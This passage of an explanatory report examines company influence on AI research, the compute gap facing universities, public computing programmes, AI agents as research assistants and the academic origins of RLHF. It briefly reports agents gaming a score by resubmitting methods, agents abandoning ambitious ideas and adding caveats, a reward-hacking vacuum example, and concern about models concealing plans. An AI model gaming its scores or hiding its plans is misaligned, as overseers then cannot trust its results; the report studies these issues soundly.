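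The Herfindahl–Hirschman index ignores how different the topics are. The Rao–Stirling index includes this by giving each pair of topics a distance, *d*, which is large when few papers combine the two. For a field with two topics, whose shares are *p* and *q*, one can write it as:

diversity = 2 × *p* × *q* × *d*

If the field is split evenly between two similar topics, at a distance of 0.2, its diversity is 0.1. If the two topics are very different, at a distance of 0.8, its diversity is 0.4. With more than two topics, one adds up the same product for every pair. A third index, named after the economist Martin Weitzman, uses only the distances between topics, not their shares. It would not change if one of the four topics in the earlier example grew to 70%, so a field can score well even if nearly everyone in it works on the same topic.

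By measures that account for each topic's share of research, AI research became much more diverse after 2012, then stopped diversifying from about 2017, with a slight decline in some versions of the analysis. Companies' share of AI research almost doubled over the decade, but the range of topics grew during the first half of it, so the timing does not fit a simple explanation in which the field narrowed because companies arrived.

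The comparison between companies and everyone else is clearer. Klinger and colleagues repeatedly drew 1,000 papers with a company author and 1,000 without one, all from after 2015, to keep group size from affecting the result. The company papers were less diverse on all nine versions of the indices. Companies did relatively more research on language, computer vision, advertising and computer hardware, and less on health, law, ethics and methods other than deep learning. They also did relatively more on adversarial attacks, which are inputs designed to fool a model, so their narrower range still included some research that matters for safety.

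The result is less certain for individual organisations. Klinger and colleagues compared 188 organisations that had each produced at least 75 AI papers, using data from 2018 to 2020 and adjusting for how much each published. They estimated the effect of being a company twice for each of the nine indices, once with a separate baseline for each organisation and once without. Fifteen of the 18 estimates linked being a company to less diversity, but only five were more than twice their standard error, a common test for ruling out chance. Only two of the nine estimates without separate baselines passed that test. The nine with them are hard to interpret, because an organisation's baseline already reflects whether it is a company.

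MIT, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley, Stanford, Google and Microsoft were among the organisations with the narrowest research, though the margins of error were wide. The four universities also collaborate with companies more than almost any other universities do. Company influence might explain why their research is narrow, but the universities may also resemble Google and Microsoft because all six compete for the same researchers and publish at the same conferences.

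### What company funding goes with

Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, studied company funding more directly, using the funders that researchers thank in their papers. Among about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences, the share with company funding rose from 0.6% in 1998 to 4% in 2016 and 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022, the last year in the data.

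To explain the decline, Gnewuch and Ruas suggest that companies moved away from conferences and released more work on preprint sites or their own websites. They also mention cost-cutting. The decline does not necessarily mean that companies lost interest.

The figures probably understate company involvement. Researchers sometimes forget to name a funder, and a paper by company employees may name none and so would count as unfunded. The database also lacked NeurIPS, a conference that many of the firms sponsor. "Big Tech" in the title is misleading, though, because the study counted every funder that was neither public nor nonprofit, including much smaller companies.

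| Funding named in the paper | Papers | Median citations | Mean citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 4,801 | 86 | 304 |
| Public or nonprofit | 25,190 | 44 | 171 |
| None | 19,820 | 10 | 49 |

The median company-funded paper received about twice as many citations as the median paper with public or nonprofit funding. Gnewuch and Ruas also report that 12% of company-funded papers were highly cited, against 4% of those with public or nonprofit funding, but this comparison is unfair and the medians are a better guide. The cutoff for "highly cited" was each group's h5-index, the largest number *h* such that *h* papers have at least *h* citations each. A company-funded paper needed 570 citations to qualify, while a publicly funded one needed 893 because there were more publicly funded papers.

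Funding type also explains little of the variation in papers' citations. Gnewuch and Ruas found a correlation of 0.133 between the two, which they interpret as explaining 13.3% of the variation. The share explained is the square of the correlation, so the correct figure is about 1.8%.

The paper's evidence that company-funded research is inward-looking is weak. The share of citations that company-funded researchers gave to other company-funded papers was about 2 percentage points above the average for the three groups, but researchers in the other two groups favoured their own group's papers by more. Company-funded researchers did cite newer work, but the difference was tiny. The works they cited were 4.79 years old on average, about seven weeks newer than the 4.92-year average for researchers with public or nonprofit money.

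### What influential papers value

Researchers who study the same topic may care about different things. Birhane and colleagues read 100 of the most-cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML, another leading conference, half from 2008 and 2009 and half from 2018 and 2019. In more than 3,500 sentences, they marked every quality that the papers presented as desirable. Performance appeared in 96% of the papers and efficiency in 84%. No paper mentioned justice or respect for persons. About two-thirds did not connect the work to any need in society, and 98 did not mention possible harm.

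Over the same decade, the share of these papers with a company author rose from 24% to 55%. The share with any corporate tie, including funding, rose from 45% to 79%. Birhane and colleagues think the values they found concentrate power among those who already have it, since prizing performance on huge datasets favours whoever owns the data and computers. Their argument is plausible for performance, but valuing efficiency can also help a university laboratory with few computers.

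The study does not show that companies introduced these values. Birhane and colleagues counted values across all 100 papers together and left comparisons between years to later research. If academics already cared mainly about performance in 2008, the arrival of companies would not explain that focus. Convention also partly explains the papers' silence about harm. NeurIPS began asking for a statement on broader impact in 2020, after all of these papers had appeared (*Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research*, 2020). A larger survey of computer science abstracts, *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025), leaves the link between values and funding to future work.

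Another way to look for company influence is to examine the papers academics write with company researchers. In *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (2024), Liang and colleagues found that papers by mixed teams, like those by company teams, are cited more but are less novel than papers by academics alone. The results also varied with who led the work. In this field, the first author has usually done most of the work and the last has usually supervised it. The most novel joint papers had academics in both positions, while the most influential had company researchers in both. The mixed teams in Houssard's study also chose research questions closer to those of companies.

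Universities also influence companies. In *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research*, Zhao, Zhao and Zhang (2026) compared the specific methods, tools and datasets in academic and company papers on language processing from 2000 to 2022. The papers became more alike, especially after major technical changes, and each group cited the other. Academia became less dominant during these changes, but we can't tell from growing similarity alone which side moved towards the other.

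### Influence or selection?

All these patterns could arise even if company money didn't change what anyone chose to study. Companies may back topics that are already growing. Google bought the Toronto team's company only after AlexNet had won the ImageNet competition, so academics had shown that deep learning worked before most of the corporate money arrived. Companies may also work with academics who already share their interests. A professor who wants to improve recommendation systems is more likely to approach Google than a professor who studies automated proofs is, and the joint papers will look like company research whether or not Google influenced them.

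Companies may also pick better researchers, which would explain part of the gap in citations. Klinger and colleagues ranked universities by how often they publish with companies. AI papers from the top ten averaged 23.4 citations, compared with 10.3 for papers from universities ranked below 500th. The top of the list includes MIT and Stanford, whose papers would attract attention without any company's help.

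To separate influence from selection, a researcher would need to compare academics who received company money with similar academics who missed out for reasons unrelated to their work. A company could run a lottery among applicants it rated equally, or a researcher could compare applicants just above and just below the cut-off for a fellowship. Subtracting the change among unsuccessful applicants from the change among recipients (a difference-in-differences calculation) would then isolate the effect of the award. If the share of papers on the sponsor's favourite topics rose from 40% to 55% among recipients and from 40% to 50% among unsuccessful applicants, the award would account for 5 percentage points of the recipients' 15-point increase.

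Even this design would miss some of the influence. If everyone who applies has already adapted their research to please the sponsor, the losers will have changed direction too, and comparing them with the winners will understate the money's influence. A second study could therefore compare how research changes after a company announces a new programme, among researchers who are eligible for it and similar ones who are not. A programme that closes suddenly would be just as useful to study. If academics went back to their old questions once the money stopped, that would suggest the money had drawn them away from those questions.

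None of the studies of grants, topics and values described here has such a design. Klinger and colleagues say their analysis is descriptive, and suggest following the topics of researchers who move to companies or work closely with them. Miserocchi and colleagues came closest by comparing accepted and rejected ICLR authors, but they measured how a paper affects a career rather than how the hope of a career affects the choice of topic. Their separate study of people who joined six large firms is more relevant. After the move, publications outside AI fell more than those on AI, which suggests that employers change what their own staff publish. But some of these people may have taken the job because they already wanted to concentrate on AI.

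Companies almost certainly influence what their own staff study, and they probably influence academics who take their money, though the size of that effect is unknown. But it is too strong to say that company money decides what the field as a whole studies. Of the conference papers that Gnewuch and Ruas studied, 51% had public or nonprofit funding and 10% had company funding. Public funders may still follow the same fashions, because governments also want quick economic results.

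### The case for company research

Other researchers evidently find company research useful. Klinger and colleagues found that papers with a company author received more than twice as many citations as others from the same year, after accounting for differences in topic and the number of institutions involved. Fame and better equipment may explain some of this difference. But companies also give away tools such as PyTorch, which lets a student at a small university build a neural network in an afternoon. Papers that introduce such tools get many of their citations because the tools save people work.

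Companies also learn from their customers which problems need solving. Better translation, search and speech recognition help many people, and an academic field that ignored them would hardly be better for being independent. Variety in research methods isn't always good, either. Klinger and colleagues accept that some academics may stick to older methods out of habit, or because they lack the skills and equipment for newer ones. If deep learning works better than the alternatives, some narrowing of research is a normal part of progress.

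Nobody knows in advance which alternative methods will be needed. A researcher who keeps working on an unfashionable method earns few citations for it, but the whole field benefits if the popular method later runs into trouble. Hinton and other academics sustained neural network research in this way. Companies have less reason to fund such work because their competitors would share the benefit, as with the basic research that Nelson and Arrow discussed.

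### How far the comparison with tobacco and drugs holds

Abdalla and Abdalla compare technology companies with the tobacco industry. In 1954, after reports linked smoking to lung cancer, American tobacco companies took out advertisements promising to cooperate with those who protect public health. They also created a council to fund independent scientists. By 1986 the council boasted of more than $130 million in support and nearly 2,600 papers. Most of the money went to research unrelated to the health effects of smoking. The people in charge, usually lawyers, rejected proposals that acknowledged smoking was dangerous and looked for research that might shift the blame to something else, such as keeping pet birds.

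The comparison holds best for how funding can distract a field. Much of the council's research was sound, so peer review of individual papers would not have revealed the problem with its choice of questions. Honest AI researchers could end up in the same position. Funding can also improve a company's reputation whatever the research finds. In 2016 Google, Microsoft, Facebook, IBM and Amazon helped found the Partnership on AI to study the technology's effects on society. Access Now, a human rights group, later left because it saw no sign that the partnership had changed its corporate members' attitudes.

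Google has used a version of this argument itself. It questioned the work of one of its critics, the Campaign for Accountability, because the group had received money from Oracle, which had an interest in harming Google.

But lawsuits forced tobacco companies to release documents that proved their intentions, and no comparable evidence exists for technology companies. Abdalla and Abdalla do not claim that the influence is deliberate, and they accept that most people think technology firms have done more good than harm. Tobacco companies also tried to cast doubt on a particular fact they privately accepted, while many questions about the effects of AI remain open.

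Abdalla and Abdalla want academics to cut or severely limit their financial ties with companies, because disclosing a conflict of interest does not remove it. This is harder to do in AI research than in tobacco research. A doctor can study smokers without a cigarette maker's permission, but an academic who wants to study a company's AI system in depth often needs the company's help and has to accept a conflict of interest to get it.

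Drug research is a closer parallel to AI research for neglected questions than for biased results. Gnewuch and Ruas point out that drug companies can overlook the needs of people on low incomes. This can happen without anyone suppressing a finding, because treatments for poor patients bring in less revenue. The shortage of company research on the ethics and law of AI may have the same cause. Researchers can check drug trials for bias by comparing company-funded trials with independent trials of the same drug. They cannot check how funding affects the choice of AI research topics in this way, because they cannot observe the papers that academics would have written with different funding.

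## What can a university laboratory do without the largest computers?

A university laboratory can do most kinds of AI research with a few good chips. The exception is training frontier models, which it could not do even with two or three times its budget.

### The size of the gap

Suppose a research group owns a machine with eight H100s, chips that Nvidia makes for AI. Going by the prices in *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024), it would have cost about $260,000 in 2024. Each chip can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so 40% of that speed is a realistic average. With about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds in a year, the machine can do:

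8 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 10²³ FLOP a year

Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The eight-chip machine would need 5,000 years to do the same computation. The estimate is uncertain because, according to Epoch AI, it relies largely on vague public statements from xAI. Even if the true figure were half as large, the machine would need 2,500 years.

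A company would need about 145,000 H100s to finish the same run in 100 days, plus compute for the experiments that come before it. OpenAI's projected spending on compute for research and development grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI. The compute behind frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so a laboratory that keeps the same machine for two years falls behind by another factor of 25.

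### What academics actually have

Ahmed and Wahed (2020) called this gap the "compute divide" in *The De-democratization of AI*. They studied 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences and found that large technology firms and the world's 50 top-ranked universities had become more prominent at the major AI conferences since 2012. The divide therefore exists among universities as well as between universities and companies.

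*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) examines the quarter of notable models that used the most compute for their time. Academic laboratories made about 65% of these models in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. In 2,333 papers from the 2021 NeurIPS conference, teams with company authors reported machines five times as powerful as other teams did, and about 30% of them had better equipment than the best-equipped academics.

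In April 2024, Khandelwal and colleagues asked 50 academics at 35 institutions what computing hardware they could use for a single project. The typical answer was four chips for days at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their university's machines at 3 out of 5 or lower. One said the wait for chips could last two or three days. The survey is small, and it spread through word of mouth, Twitter and academic Slack channels, so dissatisfied academics may have been more likely to respond.

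Larger and newer studies give similar numbers. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined 5,889 conference papers from 2022 to 2024 on foundation models, the large models that people adapt to many different tasks. The median paper used four chips, but only about one paper in six gave the number of chips. When the researchers compared 140 papers with what the first authors told them, 46% of those authors had used more chips than they had reported, often for experiments left out of the paper.

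*More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026), the most recent count, analysed 13,921 papers from three leading conferences on language processing. Among papers that gave enough detail, the median hardware speed rose from 91 trillion operations a second in 2020 to 1,248 trillion in 2025. The 2025 figure is the theoretical speed of about four A100s, the generation before the H100, or roughly a sixth of the speed of the eight-chip machine. The group in the example is well equipped by this standard.

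University computing capacity is growing, but more slowly than that of national facilities or industry. *Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions* (2025) puts yearly growth at about 18% for universities, 43% for national facilities and 78% for industry. At those rates, the ratio of industry's capacity to universities' doubles about every 20 months.

### Does less compute mean less influence?

Computing capacity is much more concentrated among papers than citations are. Chen, Bao and colleagues ranked each year's papers by reported hardware. From 2020 to 2023, the top fifth had 84–90% of the total computing capacity but only 27–32% of the citations. After adjusting for topic, year and conference, they found that papers with ten times as much hardware ranked an average of 3.5 percentile points higher in citations. Including hardware in their statistical model increased the share of variation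 in rank that it explained by less than half a percentage point.

These figures leave out experiments that groups gave up on for lack of chips, since those produced no papers to count. The study may therefore understate how much compute matters.

*Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) came closer to measuring these lost projects by asking more than 500 AI researchers in the United States what had held them back. They had rejected or abandoned projects more often for lack of data or people than for lack of compute. If their budget doubled, 52% said they would first spend the money on researchers, programmers or engineers, and about a fifth said compute. Academics and company researchers reported using similar numbers of chip-hours on their most demanding projects, although an hour on a company's chip may be worth more.

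The survey took place in mid-2022, before ChatGPT drew much of the field towards large language models, so compute is probably a more common obstacle now. Even then, 76% of respondents had at least sometimes revised a project because they lacked compute, and the heaviest users were the most worried about having enough in future. A shortage of compute therefore limited what most researchers could do, but it was not their main problem.

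### What each kind of research needs

**Theory** needs almost no compute. A mathematician can prove that a training method has some property, given certain assumptions, without training a model. But the proof cannot show that those assumptions hold for a real model with hundreds of billions of weights, so someone still has to test them.

**Evaluation** means giving a model tasks and scoring the results. This requires running the model but not training it, which costs far more, and academics can pay a company for each use of a model too large for their own machines. A university can therefore design and run good tests, but it will struggle to afford them when each task takes days. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) allowed $3,000 of paid model use for one six-day task. At that price, testing a single model on 300 such tasks could cost up to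 $900,000.

**Interpretability** is the study of how a model works internally. It requires access to the model's weights, so academics mostly study models that companies or nonprofits have released. Google's release of the language model BERT in 2018 created a small field devoted to studying it. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the number of NeurIPS papers that studied BERT or its close relatives more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, to 65.

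The usual obstacle here is memory. At two bytes per weight, a model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes, which fits easily in the 640 gigabytes of eight H100s. A model with a trillion weights takes up 2,000 gigabytes and has to be split across several machines. In the survey by Khandelwal and colleagues, 41% of academics said their university's cluster could not run one job across machines.

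**Fine-tuning** is further training of an existing model, usually on a small amount of data. The standard method needs about 16 bytes of memory per weight, because the computer has to store the weight, the planned change to it and a record of earlier changes. Eight H100s can therefore fine-tune a model with up to about 40 billion weights, or somewhat fewer in practice. Methods that change only a small set of weights can handle larger models.

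Useful safety experiments can be much smaller than this. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested ways to make models less deceptive, less inclined to flatter users and harder to trick into helping with harmful requests. Each method used about 30 minutes of fine-tuning on one H200, an H100 with more memory. But fine-tuning starts from a finished model, so it reveals little about how the original training produced the bad behaviour.

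**Training a small model from scratch** is more feasible than many academics assume. The original developers of Pythia-1B, an open language model with a billion weights, trained it on 64 chips for three days. Khandelwal and colleagues calculated that four A100s could do the same training in 18 days, down from 41 days with ordinary settings. They got most of the improvement by trying different combinations of known techniques, such as dividing the model's data among the chips and recalculating some intermediate results rather than storing them. Their figures for the Pythia family, rounded to whole days, are:

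| Weights in the model | Four A100s | Eight H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 3 days | 1 day |
| 410 million | 12 days | 3 days |
| 1 billion | 18 days | 4 days |
| 2.8 billion | 71 days | 15 days |
| 6.9 billion | 170 days | 32 days |

Khandelwal and colleagues projected these figures from the time taken by a few training steps, so the figures leave out crashes and failed attempts. A proper experiment also takes more than one run. Comparing two designs for a billion-weight model, with three runs each, would take 108 days on four A100s or 24 days on eight H100s.

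Such comparisons are worth the trouble. When OpenAI released CLIP, a model that connects images with text, researchers credited much of its success to its training objective. Khandelwal and colleagues point out that controlled experiments showed the objective mattered less than researchers had thought, but only three years after CLIP's release. Companies have little reason to find out which part of a successful training method matters, whereas academics can publish the answer.

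Developers now train small models on far more text than Pythia's did, which puts even these beyond most laboratories. A common rule of thumb for the compute needed is:

compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

Ai2's OLMo 3 family includes a model with 7 billion weights. Training a model of that size on 6 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) would take about 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP, or two and a half years on the eight-chip machine. A nonprofit with a large cluster can do it in weeks. Because Ai2 publishes how it made its models, academics in many small laboratories can study how training shapes a model's behaviour without paying for the whole run.

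No single university can train a frontier model, and a lack of chips is only part of the reason. Besiroglu and colleagues note that large clusters also need dedicated engineers to program them and handle hardware failures, while PhD students tend to work alone or in small teams.

### Do findings on small models hold for large ones?

A university can do a great deal with small models, but the evidence is mixed on whether the results apply to the systems people use.

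Chen, Wen and Kirchner found that their results carried over to larger models. They looked for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in models with roughly 2 to 7 billion weights, then applied the best method for each to a model 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The improvement persisted in all ten cases, on a test that had played no part in the search. This is encouraging, but the increase in size was modest. The larger models had at most about 33 billion weights, while the largest open models have a trillion or more.

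One well-known result about reasoning did not hold for smaller models. In 2022, researchers at Google reported that language models solved more arithmetic problems when prompted to write out their reasoning step by step. The benefit appeared only in models with around 100 billion weights. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning, and often did worse than when they answered directly. A university that tested the idea on every Pythia model in the table would have concluded, correctly for those models, that it failed. Developers have since trained much smaller models to reason in steps, so the threshold depended on the training methods of the time as well as on size.

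Safety research is also harder on small models because the problem being studied may not occur in them. Chen, Wen and Kirchner warn that some failures are too minor in weaker models for anyone to have built a test for them, yet could become dangerous in more capable ones. For example, a small model that cannot carry out a long plan is of little use for studying whether models conceal their plans.

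Researchers can reduce the risk by repeating an experiment at several sizes. An effect that grows steadily from 160 million to 6.9 billion weights is more likely to continue than one measured at a single size, though the reasoning example shows that a trend can change abruptly. Companies face the same uncertainty when they test ideas on small models before an expensive run, but they eventually find out whether the idea worked at full size, which academics often don't. A small-model result is best treated as a well-supported guess that someone with a larger model should check.

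### Public computers

Governments can give academics access to larger machines than a university would buy. The main effort in the United States is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which began as a pilot in January 2024. It offers researchers computing, data, models and training from government agencies and companies. GovExec (2026) reports that the companies include Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft, and that the pilot was due to end in January 2026. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which leads the programme, says the pilot supported more than 800 research projects and had over 25 private partners.

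In September 2026 NSF announced an operations center to make NAIRR permanent. The San Diego Supercomputer Center will run it with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The operations center will coordinate computing providers, build a single website for access and help people use the machines. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) gives the award as $35 million over five years. That money pays for staff and services, so it is not directly comparable to what companies spend on chips.

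Britain has its own AI Research Resource. One of its machines, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 chips of the same generation as the H100. The European Union and its member states buy supercomputers jointly through a body called EuroHPC. Switzerland, which is outside the EU, planned to let its universities share 10,000 H100s, according to Khandelwal and colleagues. They checked the number after a survey respondent put it at 1,000.

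Using the same assumptions as before, the Swiss machine could do about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year if it did nothing else. It would need about four years to match Grok 4's training run, and Isambard-AI would need about seven. Both machines are at least 680 times as powerful as the laboratory's, but they have many users. If the Swiss chips were split equally among 1,250 research groups, each group would get eight H100s. A government therefore has to choose whether to give many groups an adequate machine or a few groups an exceptional one.

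Access is also uneven. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that from 2014 to 2023 the most research-intensive American universities accounted for 71% of the users of NSF's shared computers and about three-quarters of the computing time. It argues that applying for resources is itself a burden. A professor with a heavy teaching load and no staff to help with proposals may never apply, even if the computing is free.

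Some people object that public money cannot catch up with private money, however governments distribute it. Gelles and colleagues put the proposals for NAIRR at $2.25 billion, a quarter of what OpenAI alone was projected to spend on research compute in 2025. Companies' total capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI. A public computer that seems impressive when it is announced will seem ordinary by the time researchers can use it.

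The usual answer is that universities should do different work from companies, so they don't need to catch up. Besiroglu and colleagues want public compute to go to research that companies are likely to neglect, including the scrutiny and interpretability of large models, safety and security, models for problems such as neglected tropical diseases, and risky ideas that might lead to new approaches. They do not want governments simply to fund more of everything, because building more powerful models could add to the risks.

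The reply is convincing for evaluation, interpretability and fine-tuning, where researchers can do much of the work with even a modest share of a public machine. It is weaker for questions about frontier training, such as when a dangerous ability first appears during a run, which academics can only answer with a very large machine of their own or a company's cooperation. Relying on Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft to help supply a resource meant partly for independent research also creates some tension, although NAIRR's mix of government and private suppliers reduces the dependence on any one of them.

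Another objection, from Gelles and colleagues, is that cheaper compute may mainly help groups that already have skilled people and good data, which would widen the gap between universities. NAIRR's plans for training and user support address part of this problem, but they do not fund the researchers and engineers whom most of the survey's respondents wanted to hire.

### Will AI agents help small teams?

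AI agents, models that plan and carry out long tasks with little supervision, could supply some of the labour that university laboratories lack. Whether they narrow or widen the gap between academia and industry depends on which parts of research they can do.

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on the open-ended kind of research that academics value most. They took research questions from two unpublished papers that academics and government researchers had submitted to NeurIPS. One was about the personas, or characters, that language models adopt. The other was about detecting when a model that analyses tables receives data unlike its training data. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question with internet access, rented chips, $3,000 of model use and six days, including a one-day extension. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as if reviewing for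 the conference.

Both rejected the agents' papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including fixing faulty rented machines and running hundreds of experiments. Their first ideas resembled those of the human authors, but the agents gave up the most ambitious ones after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. After trying a few detectors that failed, one agent decided that no good detector could exist.

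More compute would probably not have fixed the papers' problems, since both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent. Most of the same problems appeared when one task was repeated with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, although that agent spent its whole budget in just over two days.

The study covers only two papers, and the graders, who had already answered the same questions in their own way, knew that an AI had written the submissions. Some of the researchers who designed the study were known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, and they acknowledge that this could have influenced their interpretation. They published the reviews and many of the records so that others could check. Still, with scores of only 1 and 2, bias is unlikely to have made good papers look bad.

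Agents do much better when a computer can score the result. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, two of whom work at Anthropic, set agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour for which tests already existed. Five agents worked on each in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, propose a method, train a small model with it and receive a score, and all five could see one another's results. On each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

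share = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

If a method raises a model's score from 0.6 to 0.8, out of a maximum of 1, it has achieved half of the possible improvement. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of this share across three to five tests. With two tests, the geometric mean is the square root of the product of the two shares, so a method that achieves all of the possible improvement on one test and none on the other scores zero. This stopped the agents from concentrating on the easiest test.

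For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method. Their ideas covered seven of the ten problems, and in all seven the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the humans could not test or revise their proposals, and the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, so some of its lead was luck. The paper presents the result as a reason to divide the work, with people choosing what to measure, agents searching for methods and people refining what the agents find.

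The agents cost about $4 an hour each, compared with $150 for a human researcher. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960, plus the use of five chips, compared with $1,200 for one researcher's eight-hour day. A small university group could afford this. It could also benefit more than a company would, because agents are good at the engineering that universities struggle to hire for, and academics can supply the judgement that the agents in the Kirgis study lacked.

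The advantage shrinks as experiments get longer. An agent can try 150 methods when each takes half an hour on one chip. Chen, Wen and Kirchner expect that some of the harder failures will appear only when a model works for days, and that measuring them will take many long runs. If agents make it easy to come up with ideas and do the engineering, the number of experiments a group can run will matter more, and that number depends on compute.

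They also caution that the agents worked only on failures that existing tests can measure, and that these tests only imperfectly reflect behaviour in real use. A monitoring system caught cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same method to try for a higher score by chance. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that much of alignment research has no reliable test. Agents could then produce convincing work with errors that neither people nor other agents notice, and developers could wrongly conclude that a model was safe.

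Companies also have better access to the agents and to the models that need fixing. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had deliberately limited the model's ability to do frontier AI research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, by contrast, could try their approach on an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, an agent running a weaker Claude model brought it to 65% on a set of simulated conversations that test for bad behaviour, close to the 72% that Anthropic's full training achieved. The method used only about 2,400 training examples, so a university could have afforded the data, but it would have needed Anthropic's permission to use the model.

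## Which technical ideas in AI safety came from universities?

Academics have contributed to most of the main technical ideas in AI safety, but they have rarely taken one from proposal to everyday use on their own. In research on human preferences, OpenAI and DeepMind built on an idea from Berkeley, and a Stanford group then found a simpler version that companies adopted. Universities also shaped research on inputs that fool a model, on what happens inside it, and on how a small amount of bad training data can make it behave badly in general.

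### Learning what people want

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number, and somebody has to write the rule that produces it. Writing that rule is easy for chess and hard for most other tasks. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example of a robot vacuum cleaner that earns reward for cleaning up dirt, so its best strategy is to dump the dirt and clean it up again.

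Inverse reinforcement learning works out which reward would explain an expert's behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, both then at Berkeley, set out three ways of doing this in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Their main difficulty was that many rewards explain the same behaviour. A reward of zero for every action, for example, fits whatever the expert does, because it makes all behaviour equally good. They therefore looked for a reward that makes the expert's behaviour optimal and, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, separates it clearly from worse behaviour.

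Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a Berkeley team that included Russell, saw two flaws in using this method to give robots the right goals. The first is that a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning could learn to want coffee itself, when it should learn to make coffee for that person. Having the robot maximise the person's reward easily fixes this. The second flaw is harder to fix, because an expert who works efficiently is often a poor teacher. Someone who wanted the robot to learn would slow down, explain the steps and show it where to find the spare coffee.

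They therefore described the problem as a game they called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. The human and the robot both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows what it is. In one example, a person values each paperclip at *θ* and each staple at 1 − *θ*. The person makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each.

Suppose *θ* is 0.52. A person who ignored the robot would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. If the robot expects this and starts out treating every value of *θ* as equally likely, it will conclude only that *θ* is above 0.5. Its best guess is then 0.75, so it makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the person instead makes one paperclip and one staple, worth 1, the robot infers that the two are equally valuable and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person's own output is worth 0.04 less, but the robot's is worth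 3.2 more.

Solving the game takes a lot of computation, because the calculation has to cover every plan the human could follow, where a plan specifies an action for each possible value of *θ*. With three actions and ten values of *θ*, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, plans. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018), also from Berkeley, removed this exponential growth in computation by using the fact that the human already knows *θ*. That made larger problems solvable, though they were still far smaller than training a language model. The game has been more useful as a way of thinking about alignment than as a training method.

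OpenAI and DeepMind took a more practical route in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). People watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or a video game and chose the clip they preferred. A neural network learned to predict a reward that would explain their choices. Meanwhile, the system trained on the predicted reward, and its attempts provided new clips to compare.

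To connect rewards with choices, they used a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If the clips have total rewards *r*₁ and *r*₂, then:

chance of preferring clip 1 = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*₁ − *r*₂)))

Here exp means *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power in brackets. Equal rewards give a chance of 50%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Chess ratings work in much the same way, using the difference in points to predict who will win.

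People took three to five seconds per comparison, and most of the tasks needed between 15 minutes and five hours of their time. About an hour was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is easy to recognise but very hard to describe with a formula.

Most of the ideas behind Christiano and colleagues' method came from universities. They say that they followed the same basic approach as Riad Akrour and colleagues, who worked near Paris. They also say that their way of asking for comparisons closely follows one from Aaron Wilson and colleagues at Oregon State University. The French experiments involved systems with at most four degrees of freedom, or independent ways of moving, and the Oregon group tested its method on simulated answers. Christiano and colleagues used real people and robots with dozens of degrees of freedom, and describe this increase in scale as their main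 contribution. They also note that their method is a special case of the Berkeley game in which the human can only state preferences.

### How Stanford simplified the method

OpenAI later used this approach for language models, including ChatGPT. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns from their choices, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to increase its reward. Developers must train several models and generate new answers throughout training, and the process is often unstable.

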